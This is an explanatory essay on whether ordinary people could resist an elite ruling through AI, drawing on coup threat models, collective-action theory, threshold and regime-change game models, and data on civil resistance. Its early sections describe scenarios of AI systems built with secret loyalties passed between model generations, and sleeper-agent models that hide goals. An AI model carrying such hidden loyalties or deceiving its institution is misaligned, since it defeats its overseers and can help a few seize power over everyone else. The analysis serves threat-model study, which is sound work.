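# Could most people resist a small elite that controls powerful AI?

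## What is the worry, and what power does a majority have now?

An AI-empowered elite is a small group, such as a government's leaders or an AI company's heads, that controls other people mainly through AI systems it commands. No ruler has yet had that kind of control. Governments have always needed many people to fight for them, administer their territory and produce what they consume, and those people could refuse. Some researchers now expect AI systems that can do the work of soldiers, clerks and engineers, and worry that whoever commands them could rule without much regard for anyone else. The dispute is over whether the rest of the population could still resist.

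People have long observed that rulers depend on the ruled. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume was surprised by how easily the few govern the many, given that "Force is always on the side of the governed". He attributed this to opinion. People obey because they think the government serves the public interest, or because they accept its right to power and the existing rights to property. Hume granted that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive harmless subjects like animals, against their will, but each still had to win over his own guards. By Hume's argument, even the worst despot needs the consent of his guards, but guards that run on software would have no opinions to win over.

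An elite now needs workers as well as guards. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders of such large undertakings have to persuade their workers that the work is at least acceptable. An AI workforce would remove the need to employ these people or persuade them.

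### How a small group could seize power

80,000 Hours distinguishes three ways power could become concentrated in a few hands. A group could use AI to take over existing institutions, it could grow so rich from AI that it bypasses them, or most people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interest. The charity reports that the experts it consulted disagree about which matters most. It worries mainly about combinations, since wealth buys political influence and control of information protects both.

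In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine in detail how institutions could be taken over. They think the most likely plotters are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and they identify three risk factors.

One worry is an AI workforce that is personally loyal to a leader. Developers could build loyalty into AI, whereas a leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human staff. Such a workforce could come about without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict. As a result, some of the robots will carry out an illegal order.

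Another is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. The head of an AI company could tell the company's research AIs to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, and an army could eventually buy one of the later models. Researchers have already built demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that hide a goal until they can act on it. In April 2025, Forethought judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that nobody could easily add it to a prominent system unnoticed.

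The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities in weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion. If everyone had them, rival groups could hold each other in check, but several pressures restrict access. Training costs keep rising, developers have good safety reasons to withhold dangerous abilities from the public, and a company whose AI does its research needs fewer human researchers with access. A group with exclusive access could design and build its own force, so it would not need any machines already in the army's service.

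Forethought says that all three factors require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Personal and secret loyalties also require governments and armies to put such systems in charge of important work, so better models alone would not complete either path. The case rests on reasoning about incentives and on the history of coups. Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, where they could keep other forces from intervening. Mature democracies hardly ever had one. This record is decent evidence that a small force can take a capital, but much weaker evidence that it can go on governing a hostile country, because the winners of past coups still needed people to staff the government. Forethought answers that AI workers would fill those posts, so whether a small force could stay in power would depend on how completely AI replaced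 human staff.

80,000 Hours also lists several forces that work against such a concentration of power. Runaway progress in AI may never come, or may slow down soon enough for laggards to catch up. Commercial competition may keep strong models available to ordinary customers. People who hold power today will fight to keep it, so a would-be ruler would have many capable opponents.

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Success in it would not remove this worry, because a perfectly obedient system can obey one person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate challenge from takeover by AI.

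### How influence could fade without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route in which nobody has to plot. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve human wants tolerably well, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. In the United States, for instance, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, so the economy has to respond to what people want.

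If AI can do the work more cheaply, it makes sense for each firm to replace staff, and firms that hold back lose ground to those that don't. Wages shrink as a share of income, and household spending shrinks with them. States that draw their revenue from AI companies have less reason to keep citizens educated and content. The newly rich companies spend some of their money on shaping law and public opinion, which speeds up the next round of these changes. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power suddenly and even if people stay comfortable for much of that time.

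Their best historical evidence is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue or similar income. Because such a state depends less on its citizens' taxes, it can become more independent of them. The comparison is suggestive but limited. An oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, so it can't show what happens when a state no longer depends on its people at all.

Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment may give people who want to resist no date or culprit to point to. It also need not produce an elite, since Kulveit and colleagues consider the possibility that real control passes to the AI systems themselves. But if a few owners and officials do stay in command, they end up in much the same position as the winners of a coup.

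### What a majority can withhold or use

The power that ordinary people hold today comes in several forms.

- They can stop working. Dockers who walk out can close a port, and the employer must bargain or find other hands. AI labour would be those other hands, which is why Forethought expects that strikes against a coup might fail.
- They can stop paying. If most shopkeepers in a country refuse a new tax, the treasury must either give way or pay for enforcement on a huge scale. Even the basic work of a democratic state, Kulveit and colleagues note, relies on widespread voluntary compliance.
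- They can disobey. A registrar can decline to strike the government's opponents off the electoral roll, and a soldier can refuse to fire. Disobedience may also spread, because officials follow the rules partly in the expectation that other officials will, as *The Law of Constitutional Capture* observes.
- They can vote. A government that lets food prices run away can lose office at the next election. This lever is far from universal: by 80,000 Hours' count, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.
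- They can gather in numbers. A crowd that fills the centre of a capital may be too large for the police to arrest. Often the threat is enough, and Kulveit and colleagues treat the possibility of revolt as a last resort that restrains even autocrats.

Strikes, tax refusal and disobedience all work by denying rulers something they need, so they lose force as rulers need it less. Votes depend on obedience, because an election removes a president only if officials count honestly and the palace guards accept the result. The power of crowds depends least on their being useful to anyone, and most on what the other side is able and willing to do to them. Some writers therefore argue that a majority should use its leverage before automation erodes it.

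### Why a shared interest does not produce action

Even if nearly everyone would be better off without the elite, they would not necessarily act together to remove it. The American economist Mancur Olson wrote in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that in a large group, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless coercion or some separate reward makes them. This is the collective action problem, in which people fail to reach a goal that many of them share because each would rather leave the effort and risk to others.

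Suppose a contribution costs a person $100 and produces $2,000 of benefit, shared evenly by the whole group whether or not its members helped. In a group of ten, the contributor gets back $200, a gain of $100 even if nobody else contributes, so she acts. In a group of a million, she gets back a fifth of a cent for her $100. If all million contributed, each would receive $2,000 for $100. But if the other 999,999 contribute and she doesn't, she still receives almost the whole $2,000 and keeps her $100. In a group this large, she is better off not contributing, whatever the others do. Economists call this free riding. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, a dictionary entry on the subject, explains that a member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million.

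Revolts are lumpier, since they tend to succeed or fail as a whole. One more participant matters only by making success a little likelier. Write *p* for that increase in probability, *B* for what success is worth to the person and *c* for what joining costs her. A purely self-interested person joins only if

*p* × *B* > *c*.

If she values a free country at a hundred years' income, and her presence raises the chance of success by one in a million, then *p* × *B* is one ten-thousandth of a year's income, or about twelve minutes' pay in a working year of 2,000 hours. A night in a cell is worse than losing twelve minutes' pay. Olson applied the same reasoning to Marx's theory of class struggle. He argued that a worker who expected to gain from a workers' government would still not find it rational to risk his life to bring one about, because he would enjoy its policies whether or not he had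 helped.

Olson described two exceptions. Small groups can act together because each member has a noticeable stake and can bargain with the rest. Large groups can do so if they have what he called selective incentives, which reward or penalize individuals according to whether they did their share. Examples include picket lines and union rules that make membership a condition of employment.

Both exceptions favour the elite. A dozen executives or generals are a small group in Olson's sense, while their subjects are the largest group there is. The subjects also lack the usual remedy for free riding, which is legal compulsion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of pollution, where the law compels everybody because one person's restraint makes no visible difference. A movement against the people who control the state can hardly rely on the state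 to make people take part. Olson also remarked that the unemployed have no workplace where they naturally gather and no job that an organisation could make conditional on membership. Mass automation would therefore make strikes less useful and take away the places where people have found it easiest to organise them.

Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis", as the political economist Elinor Ostrom recounts. Taken literally, that is too strong, because people do vote, strike and march, sometimes at great risk. Olson conceded that altruistic or irrational people might act for a group, but he seems to have been too confident that this seldom mattered in practice. People also act from anger, loyalty or shame, which the inequality above leaves out. And *p* is not always tiny, since someone whose example brings in a thousand others has a much larger effect than she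 would alone. But the argument still supports the narrower conclusion that a majority's interest in resisting is not, on its own, a reason to predict that it will resist.

### Wanting, coordinating and succeeding

People who argue about resistance often fail to separate three questions: whether people would want to resist, whether those who want to could coordinate, and whether coordinated action would succeed. For example, saying that the public would never stand for an AI dictatorship addresses only whether people would want to resist. Others say that drones could defeat any crowd, but this assumes that a crowd would form and addresses only whether it would succeed.

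For resistance to succeed, enough people have to want it, they have to coordinate, and they have to win. The chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it. If each chance were 70%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the product would be about 34%. So moderate advantages in persuasion, surveillance and force could together make an elite secure, even if none of them is overwhelming. It helps the majority that an elite relying on a single advantage, such as propaganda, would have to make it nearly perfect.

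The questions do affect one another, because people who expect to lose are less willing to join. This is why, as Forethought notes, plotters often try to make a coup look as if it has already succeeded. Hume argued that a tyrant's own bodily strength does not reach far, and that the rest of his power depends on what each of us thinks or on "the presumed opinion of others". A ruler who has lost the support of nearly everyone can therefore stay in power as long as each person believes that the others still obey.

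## How does a silent majority reach a tipping point?

Whether people join a protest depends partly on how many others they expect to find there, since a larger crowd makes each person safer. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modeled this by giving each person a threshold, the share of the group that she must see acting before she joins. People who feel strongly or have little to lose have low thresholds, and someone with a threshold of zero will act alone.

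### How one person can decide the outcome

Imagine 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and this continues until all 100 are rioting. A chain like this, in which each group that joins pushes the next group past its threshold, is called a cascade.

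If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, one person still breaks the window, but the riot ends there because everybody else needs to see at least two rioters. The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter expected newspapers to describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. He warned against inferring what people want from what a crowd does.

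The same reasoning works for any crowd. Let *F*(*r*) be the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. If a share *r* is acting in one round, then a share *F*(*r*) acts in the next, and the process stops when

*F*(*r*) = *r*.

Granovetter applied this rule to crowds of 100 whose thresholds form a bell curve around an average of 25. When the spread is narrow, few people have thresholds near zero, and the riot stops growing at about six people or fewer. When the standard deviation, a measure of spread, passes about 12.2, nearly everybody joins, even though the average threshold is still 25.

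Chance and friendship also affect whether a riot spreads. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds are spread evenly, 37% of them will contain nobody willing to start. Another 14% will contain one such person but nobody who would join after seeing a single rioter, so just over half of all crowds end with one rioter or none. People may also give more weight to what their friends do. Suppose someone with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100 with 48 rioters, and 15 of her 20 friends there are rioting. If she counts each friend twice, she gets 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

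Real people are less exact than this, which can help a movement. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members sometimes act slightly too early or too late. By their formula, each of the two people with threshold 2 in the stalled crowd has about a 45% chance of joining in any round, even though only one person is rioting. One of them will probably join soon, closing the gap that stopped the riot. In the simulations, most of the fragility that Granovetter found disappeared. A little randomness could also start a cascade in a group with too few instigators, and these effects grew with the size of the group. So a large population is less likely than Granovetter's square to depend on one missing person, but it can still get stuck where the gap in thresholds is wide. Both results come from calculation and simulation. Granovetter's article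 used riots as an illustration and did not test the model on real ones.

### Why nobody saw 1989 coming

In Granovetter's square, each person can see how many others have joined. Under a dictatorship, people also want to know how many others would like to join, but those others have good reason to hide it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means publicly misrepresenting what one wants, usually from fear. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), Kuran argued that people who dislike their government tend to conceal it while the opposition looks weak. A government can therefore seem unshakeable and then lose its support after the opposition appears to grow slightly.

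Granovetter's second crowd shows how this could happen. Suppose it stands for a country with one open dissident. Over the years prices rise, a war goes badly, and people privately lose patience. Their thresholds fall a little, but as long as nobody's falls to 1, the country still has one open dissident, and an observer counting protesters would see no change. Then one person's threshold drops from 2 to 1, and soon everybody is in the street.

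Communist governments across Eastern Europe lost power in 1989 with a speed that surprised their opponents as much as their leaders. Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, attributed the surprise to preference falsification. By hiding their dislike of the governments, he wrote, East Europeans "misled everyone, including themselves" about whether an uprising could succeed. In an interview with Yascha Mounk for the online magazine Persuasion, Kuran gave older examples of revolutions that came as a surprise. Only weeks before the revolution of February 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would never see the great revolution. Kuran also said that people dislike falsifying their preferences and suffer for it, which gives them a reason to stop as soon as it seems safe.

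The theory explains well why revolts come as a surprise, but it is hard to use to predict them. People in a quiet country may be mostly content, or many may oppose the government but be too frightened to say so, and their public behavior looks the same either way. Historians usually learn about hidden discontent after a revolt has succeeded, when people have a new reason to falsify their preferences and claim that they always opposed the old government. Some silent populations have risen up, but that does not show that most are ready to.

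### What the Leipzig marches told onlookers

Protesters marched in the East German city of Leipzig on Monday evenings in the autumn of 1989. Several thousand marched in late September, about 70,000 on 9 October and several hundred thousand by early November. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann explained this growth by what people who had stayed at home learned from each march.

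In her account, people give something up to march, so marching is credible evidence that they are unhappy with the government. Onlookers compare turnout with what they expected. They discount committed activists, who would have marched under almost any government, and learn more from ordinary people. If turnout is higher than expected, onlookers conclude that discontent is more widespread and the government worse than they had thought, and some of them march the following week. Even a modest march can therefore have a large effect if nobody expected it. If turnout is lower than expected, the movement may fade.

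In Granovetter's model, a bigger crowd offers safety in numbers, so it meets more people's thresholds for joining but leaves those thresholds unchanged. In Lohmann's, the crowd also changes what people believe, which may lower their thresholds. The rising turnout in Leipzig fits both explanations, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. East Germans were also learning from other events, such as the flight of thousands of their fellow citizens through Hungary. The marches could continue only because the security forces did not open fire on 9 October.

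### A game in which everyone knows the regime's strength

Thresholds describe how people respond to each other. To explain why the thresholds are where they are, economists derive them from what people believe and what they stand to lose by acting, using a model called the regime-change game. Its central quantity is regime strength, θ, the share of the population that must act for the regime to fall.

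Each person decides, without seeing what the others do, whether to act. Acting costs *t*, whatever the outcome, and brings a gain of 1 if the regime falls. So *t* is the participation cost as a fraction of what success would be worth to the participant, and it lies between 0 and 1. A participant ends up with 1 − *t* if the regime falls and −*t* if it survives. Anyone who stays at home gets 0. If *P* is the chance that the regime falls, a participant can expect

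*P* × (1 − *t*) + (1 − *P*) × (−*t*) = *P* − *t*,

so it pays to act when *P* is greater than *t*.

Suppose first that everybody knows θ exactly, and that it lies between 0 and 1. If each person expects all the others to act, each expects the regime to fall. Acting then yields 1 − *t*, which is better than 0, so everybody acts and the regime falls. If each person expects nobody else to act, each expects the regime to survive, because one person in a large population makes no difference. Acting then yields −*t*, so everybody stays at home and the regime survives. Either expectation proves correct if everybody holds it, and nothing in the game favours one outcome over the other. This is true whether the regime is weak, with θ at 0.1, or strong, with θ at 0.9.

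Outside that range, people's expectations don't affect whether the regime survives. If θ is 0 or less, the regime collapses even if nobody acts. If θ is greater than 1, it survives even when the entire population acts.

### What changes when each person sees something slightly different

In practice, nobody knows θ exactly. Each person has a private signal, which is information only they see, such as a remark by a cousin in the army. Suppose each signal is equally likely to be anywhere within a distance *e* of the true θ, and that people have no other information about θ. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) uses this version, which has one outcome for each θ instead of two. Finding that outcome takes only a few steps.

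A low signal suggests a weak regime, so people act if their signal is below some cutoff, *k*. The stronger the regime really is, the fewer people receive signals below *k*. The regime therefore falls only if its strength is no higher than some threshold, *h*. Two conditions determine *k* and *h*.

At strength *h*, just enough people act. Signals then run from *h* − *e* to *h* + *e*, and the share of them below *k* must equal *h*:

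(*k* − *h* + *e*) / 2*e* = *h*.

A person whose signal is exactly *k* must be indifferent between acting and staying at home, so for her the chance that the regime falls must equal *t*. She knows that θ is somewhere between *k* − *e* and *k* + *e*, and the regime falls if θ is no higher than *h*:

(*h* − *k* + *e*) / 2*e* = *t*.

Now add the two equations. On the left, *k* and *h* cancel and leave 2*e* / 2*e*, which is 1. On the right is *h* + *t*. So

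*h* = 1 − *t*.

The regime falls if θ is below 1 − *t*, and otherwise it survives. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the error, *e*, so the result holds even when everybody's information is almost perfect.

This is partly because the person at the cutoff does not know whether her signal is higher or lower than most other people's. Every turnout from nobody to everybody seems equally likely to her, so the chance that turnout reaches *h* is 1 − *h*. She is indifferent when this chance equals *t*.

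When everyone knew θ, people could settle on either outcome, but a tiny error in their signals leaves only one. Lukyanov explains this by reasoning inwards from the two extremes. People with signals below −*e* know that the regime will collapse anyway, so they act. People with slightly higher signals realise that those people may be acting, which makes success likely enough for them to act too, and the same reasoning continues upwards. At the other end, people with signals above 1 + *e* know that the regime cannot fall, so they stay at home, which discourages those just below them. The two chains of reasoning meet at the same cutoff. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, proved that there is also only one solution when the errors follow a bell curve.

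Take a regime of strength θ = 0.5 and signals that are accurate to within 0.1. If *t* is 0.3, the regime falls at any strength up to 0.7, and the cutoff signal is 0.74. Everybody's signal is between 0.4 and 0.6, so everybody acts and the regime falls. Now suppose the government lengthens prison sentences until *t* is 0.8. The regime then falls only at strengths up to 0.2, the cutoff signal is 0.14, and nobody acts. People want change as much as before, and if they all acted, they would still win and each be better off by 0.2. They stay at home because each doubts that enough others will come.

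The formula in *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) implies that, under private signals, protest dies out only when the regime's strength is above 1 − *t*, although the paper says this happens across the whole range from 0 to 1. A moderately strong regime can therefore still fall without a public announcement if people risk little by protesting.

A committed minority also helps. Lukyanov and Makhmudova added a share *a* of partisans who act regardless of their signals, and everyone else knows how large that share is. In their equations, the regime then falls if its strength θ is at most 1 − *t*(1 − *a*). If *t* is 0.8, partisans would have to make up 37.5% of the population to bring down a regime with θ = 0.5.

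### Why visible events matter

A public signal is information that everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees. In December 1989, for example, Romanian state television was broadcasting a speech by the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu when the crowd began to jeer. Viewers learned that he was weaker than he seemed, and that everyone else watching had learned this too. Such an event creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on.

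A sufficiently precise public signal can bring back the second outcome. The condition depends on how it compares with the private ones. Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors in private signals and τ that of the error in the public signal, with both kinds of error following a bell curve. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, use equations from which it follows that there is only one outcome as long as

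σ ≤ 2.51 × τ²,

where 2.51 is the square root of 2π, rounded. When τ is small enough to break this condition, two outcomes become possible, provided that the public signal does not point to a regime so weak or so strong that the matter is settled.

With σ at 0.1, the public signal needs a τ below about 0.2, so it can be nearly twice as inaccurate as each person's private information. The regime with θ = 0.5 survived when *t* was 0.8. If a public event then indicates a strength of 0.5, with τ at 0.1, the equations have two stable solutions. In one, practically everybody acts and the regime would fall at almost any strength below 1. In the other, practically nobody acts. Success has become possible again, even though the regime's strength and *t* have not changed.

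The public signal has this effect because people use it to predict what others will do. Private messages are less useful for this. If Anna texts Ben that she will march and he confirms, he cannot be sure that she received his confirmation. If she replies to confirm it, she has the same doubt about her reply, and no finite number of messages removes it. Ova cites a proof that perfectly rational people would therefore never take the risk. Real people usually settle for one or two confirmations, so the difficulty is smaller among friends than the proof implies, but it is more serious for a million strangers.

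A public event does not guarantee success, because it can lead people to expect either outcome. A badly attended march is a public signal that favours the regime. Governments also send such signals by putting police on every corner. Lukyanov warns that citizens may take this as a sign of fear and become bolder. But in the equilibrium he solves for, the crackdown stops all protest, because only a government strong enough to survive would find it worthwhile. His warning is plausible, but it rests on informal reasoning and on other research about authoritarian states.

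### Three things AI could change

With private signals, the regime falls only if θ + *t* is less than 1. An AI-empowered elite could therefore secure itself by raising either number, or by raising both slightly. For example, a regime with θ = 0.5 and *t* = 0.3 is in danger, but at θ = 0.6 and *t* = 0.45 it is safe, even though more than half of the population could still bring it down by acting together.

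AI could raise the strength θ if machines replaced soldiers and police, or if strikes no longer stopped production. If θ rose above 1, protest would fail even if it were safe and easy and people could communicate perfectly.

Surveillance could raise *t* by making punishment more certain. But *t* is a ratio, so it also rises when people value success less. If propaganda or comfort makes a population less eager for change, *t* rises even if the police do nothing new.

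AI could also remove public signals, for example if personalised media left people with few events that they knew others had seen, or distort private ones. Lukyanov and Makhmudova studied citizens who take propaganda at face value. In the example with *t* at 0.3, people act if their signals are below 0.74. If propaganda makes the regime look stronger by 0.3, signals run from 0.7 to 0.9 and only a fifth of the population acts, when half is needed. The regime survives even though its real strength hasn't changed. Citizens who suspected the bias would correct for some of it, so this is close to the worst case. All three quantities could also move in the majority's favour, for instance if people used AI to organise more safely.

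### What if people gain without taking part?

In the game, only those who act receive the gain of 1. This is a large assumption, since people who stay at home during a revolution also enjoy the freedom it brings. If they received the full gain too, they would expect *P* and participants would expect *P* − *t*. Acting would then always be worse by *t*, so nobody would act at any strength above 0, which is Olson's free-rider problem.

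So the gain has to be one of Olson's selective incentives, such as a post in the new government, pride, or relief from the shame of having let friends go alone. Suppose a share *s* of the total gain goes only to participants and everyone receives the rest. A participant gets *P* − *t* and a non-participant gets *P* × (1 − *s*), so acting is worthwhile only if *P* is greater than *t*/*s*. The regime then falls if its strength is below 1 − *t*/*s*. With *t* at 0.3 and *s* at 0.5, that limit is 0.4, so the regime with θ = 0.5, which fell in the first example, now survives. Movements raise *s* by honouring their members and looking after the families of prisoners.

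People also play the game only once, whereas real movements try again. Ova notes that when people can learn from failed attempts, several outcomes become possible again and protest can come in waves, even without an outside public signal. This is closer to what happened in Leipzig. Trying again helps a majority only if its members survive the failures and remain free to act.

It is also doubtful that people reason as the game requires, because its single outcome depends on a long chain of thoughts about what others think. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that gave the theory only limited support, and others in which people seemed to reason just a few steps ahead. The formula 1 − *t* is therefore better for judging which changes help or hurt a regime than for predicting the exact point at which it falls.

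### What coup data can and cannot show

Baker and colleagues tried to estimate such a game from records of coups in about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. The records cover 10,764 country-years (one country in one year). Coups were attempted in 839 of these and succeeded in 376. In their version of the game, successful participants gain *b* and unsuccessful ones lose 1. When private signals are almost exact, the regime falls if its strength is no more than *b*/(1 + *b*). This is the same rule as before. With a gain of 1 − *t* and a loss of *t*, *b* is (1 − *t*)/*t*, so the limit is 1 − *t*.

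They then estimated how a country's circumstances affected the appeal of a coup and, separately, the strength of the regime. Higher incomes, faster growth, more democracy and longer-lived institutions were each associated with lower appeal. These factors had little measurable connection with regime strength, which the researchers could estimate only from the few years in which someone attempted a coup. Measures to prevent coups were associated with weaker regimes, perhaps because threatened rulers are the ones who adopt them. In a simulation, making every country more democratic by one standard deviation reduced the number of coups by about 7%.

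Participation was strongly correlated with success. Of 82 coups with broad popular support, 71 succeeded, while all 198 classed as conspiracies failed. The labels may partly explain this split, since plots that the authorities expose early probably count as conspiracies. The researchers also had no turnout figures, so they assumed more than 90% participation in every popular coup and less than 10% in every conspiracy.

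The study cannot test whether private signals produce a single outcome, because it assumes that they do. Its estimate of the error in private signals, typically about 1.75, falls within the limit of 2.51, but the researchers imposed that limit to make the estimation work. When they simulated people having more reliable information, the number of successful coups hardly changed, while the number of failed coups with broad support fell from three to about one. The number of attempts could not change, because in this model it depends only on the appeal of a coup.

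That last assumption matters most for a silent majority. The model treats every year without a coup attempt as one in which overthrowing the government would have brought no benefit. It would therefore count a country whose people hate their rulers but expect to lose as one where a coup had no appeal, which is the mistake that Granovetter and Kuran warned against. The study also calls the players citizens, but coups are often carried out by officers, who can reward each other with posts and need few people to succeed, so its estimates of regime strength cannot show how many unarmed civilians it would take to bring down a government.

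## How many people have been enough in the past?

Records of popular uprisings bear on this question more directly than records of coups. In 2006 Erica Chenoweth, then finishing a doctorate on terrorism, attended a workshop whose readings claimed that unarmed movements could be more effective than armed ones. Chenoweth suspected that the famous victories, such as the overthrow of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines, were outliers. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*, Maria Stephan, a political scientist at the workshop, challenged Chenoweth to design a study to test the claim. The resulting article, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%.

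### What counts as a campaign, and as success

Stephan and Chenoweth defined a campaign as a series of observable, continuous tactics in pursuit of a political goal. It could last for days or years but, unlike a riot, it needed recognisable leaders. Nearly all the campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or secede from a country, so the American civil rights movement is not among them. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. If it won only substantial concessions, such as local autonomy, they counted it as a limited success. They counted campaigns still under way in 2006 as failures. For a later book they shortened the period to one year from the campaign's peak, which is why India's struggle against British rule counts as only a partial success.

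Success rates like these depend on which attempts are counted. Historians and journalists notice large movements but may never record a protest that the police break up in its first week. Stephan and Chenoweth called this the major limitation of their study and asked experts to help them find missing failures. Armed groups that collapse early are missing too, because one of the study's sources for violent campaigns includes only those with at least 1,000 battle deaths, but nobody knows whether the two gaps are equally large. Alexei Anisin, whose objections appear in an encyclopedia entry on the *3.5% rule*, argues that the data omit failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent ones. The 53% is therefore closer to the success rate of movements that had already grown large than to the chances of a few people about to start one.

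The "nonviolent" category also includes a good deal of disorder. Anisin notes that crowds with sticks, stones and burning cars were pivotal in some revolutions, and Kadivar and Ketchley, in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, found that riots tended to accompany political liberalisation. The data are therefore stronger evidence for the advantage of mostly unarmed crowds over armed insurgents than for an advantage of entirely peaceful crowds over disorderly ones.

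### Why unarmed campaigns did better

Stephan and Chenoweth argue that more people are willing to join an unarmed movement than an armed one, and that violence against an unarmed movement is more likely to backfire, by bringing new people into the streets and turning the government's own supporters against it. They expected unarmed campaigns to lead more soldiers, police and officials to refuse orders or change sides. A soldier who faces gunmen has good reason to stand by his comrades, but he has less to fear from an unarmed crowd and may be ashamed to fire on it.

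Much of this fits their results. Among campaigns that met with a violent crackdown, the nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully. Large-scale defections from the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances. Aid from a foreign state more than tripled them, while international sanctions made no measurable difference. But contrary to what the researchers expected, nonviolent methods had no significant effect on whether the security forces defected. Defections probably help campaigns succeed, though some soldiers may also desert a government because they see it losing.

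### Where the 3.5% figure comes from

In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth claimed that no campaign in the same data had failed once 3.5% of the population had taken part in a peak event. The claim built on earlier work by the political scientist Mark Lichbach. Commons Library, an online archive for activists, explains that the figure refers to the people present at a single event, usually the largest demonstration. In a country of ten million, one march of 350,000 people would reach it, but four marches of 100,000 would not, even if each drew different people.

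In the United States, 3.5% of the population is nearly 12 million people. Chenoweth's team estimated that between 2 million and 4.8 million people joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 14 June 2025, according to Harvard Kennedy School. Those protests were among the largest in the country's history, but drew at most about 1.4% of the population.

Even so, 3.5% is far below the regime strength of 0.5 in the worked examples of the regime-change game. One explanation is that marchers are only the most visible part of a movement. Chenoweth thinks a turnout of this size usually reflects much wider support, and some of the other supporters may be striking, sheltering fugitives or serving in the police.

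Chenoweth has since qualified the claim in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024), which treats the figure as a rule of thumb that describes past movements but does not guarantee the success of future ones. A movement in Bahrain between 2011 and 2014 failed decisively although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Harvard Magazine also lists Brunei as an exception. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, although larger movements do succeed more often.

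Another problem with treating 3.5% as a target is that the movements in the data grew before anyone had heard of the rule, and mostly before anyone could gather a crowd online. Their organisers had to train volunteers, build alliances and win over doubters to bring out that many people, and this work may have contributed as much to their success as the size of the crowd. A movement that reaches 3.5% today without that work may be less likely to succeed.

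### Why success became rarer

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the list to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Of the 565 that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded outright, almost the same as before. But the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from a peak of 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% since 2010. Armed campaigns since 2010 did even worse, at 8%. Nonviolent campaigns also became more frequent, with 96 starting between 2010 and 2019. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) reports that 91 of 199 nonviolent campaigns from 1990 to 2020 succeeded, or 46%, but this average combines the high success rate of the 1990s with the lower rate since 2010.

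Chenoweth's 2020 article attributes the fall mainly to changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Social media made it easy to gather a crowd at short notice without building an organisation that could call a general strike, negotiate or survive the arrest of its leaders. Movements came to rely on marches, which disrupt the economy less than strikes. Violent fringes also became more common, appearing in 30% to 35% of nonviolent movements from the 1970s until 2010 and in more than half during the following decade. Street fighting puts off potential supporters and gives the police an excuse to use force.

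The same article considers whether governments had become harder to overthrow, but finds this explanation less convincing. The two explanations are hard to separate, however. Movements may be smaller because the police are better at watching them, and Chenoweth notes that governments infiltrate movements to provoke them into violence. Changes in nonviolent movements also cannot explain why armed ones failed more often, although armed groups had lost much of their foreign backing when the Cold War ended.

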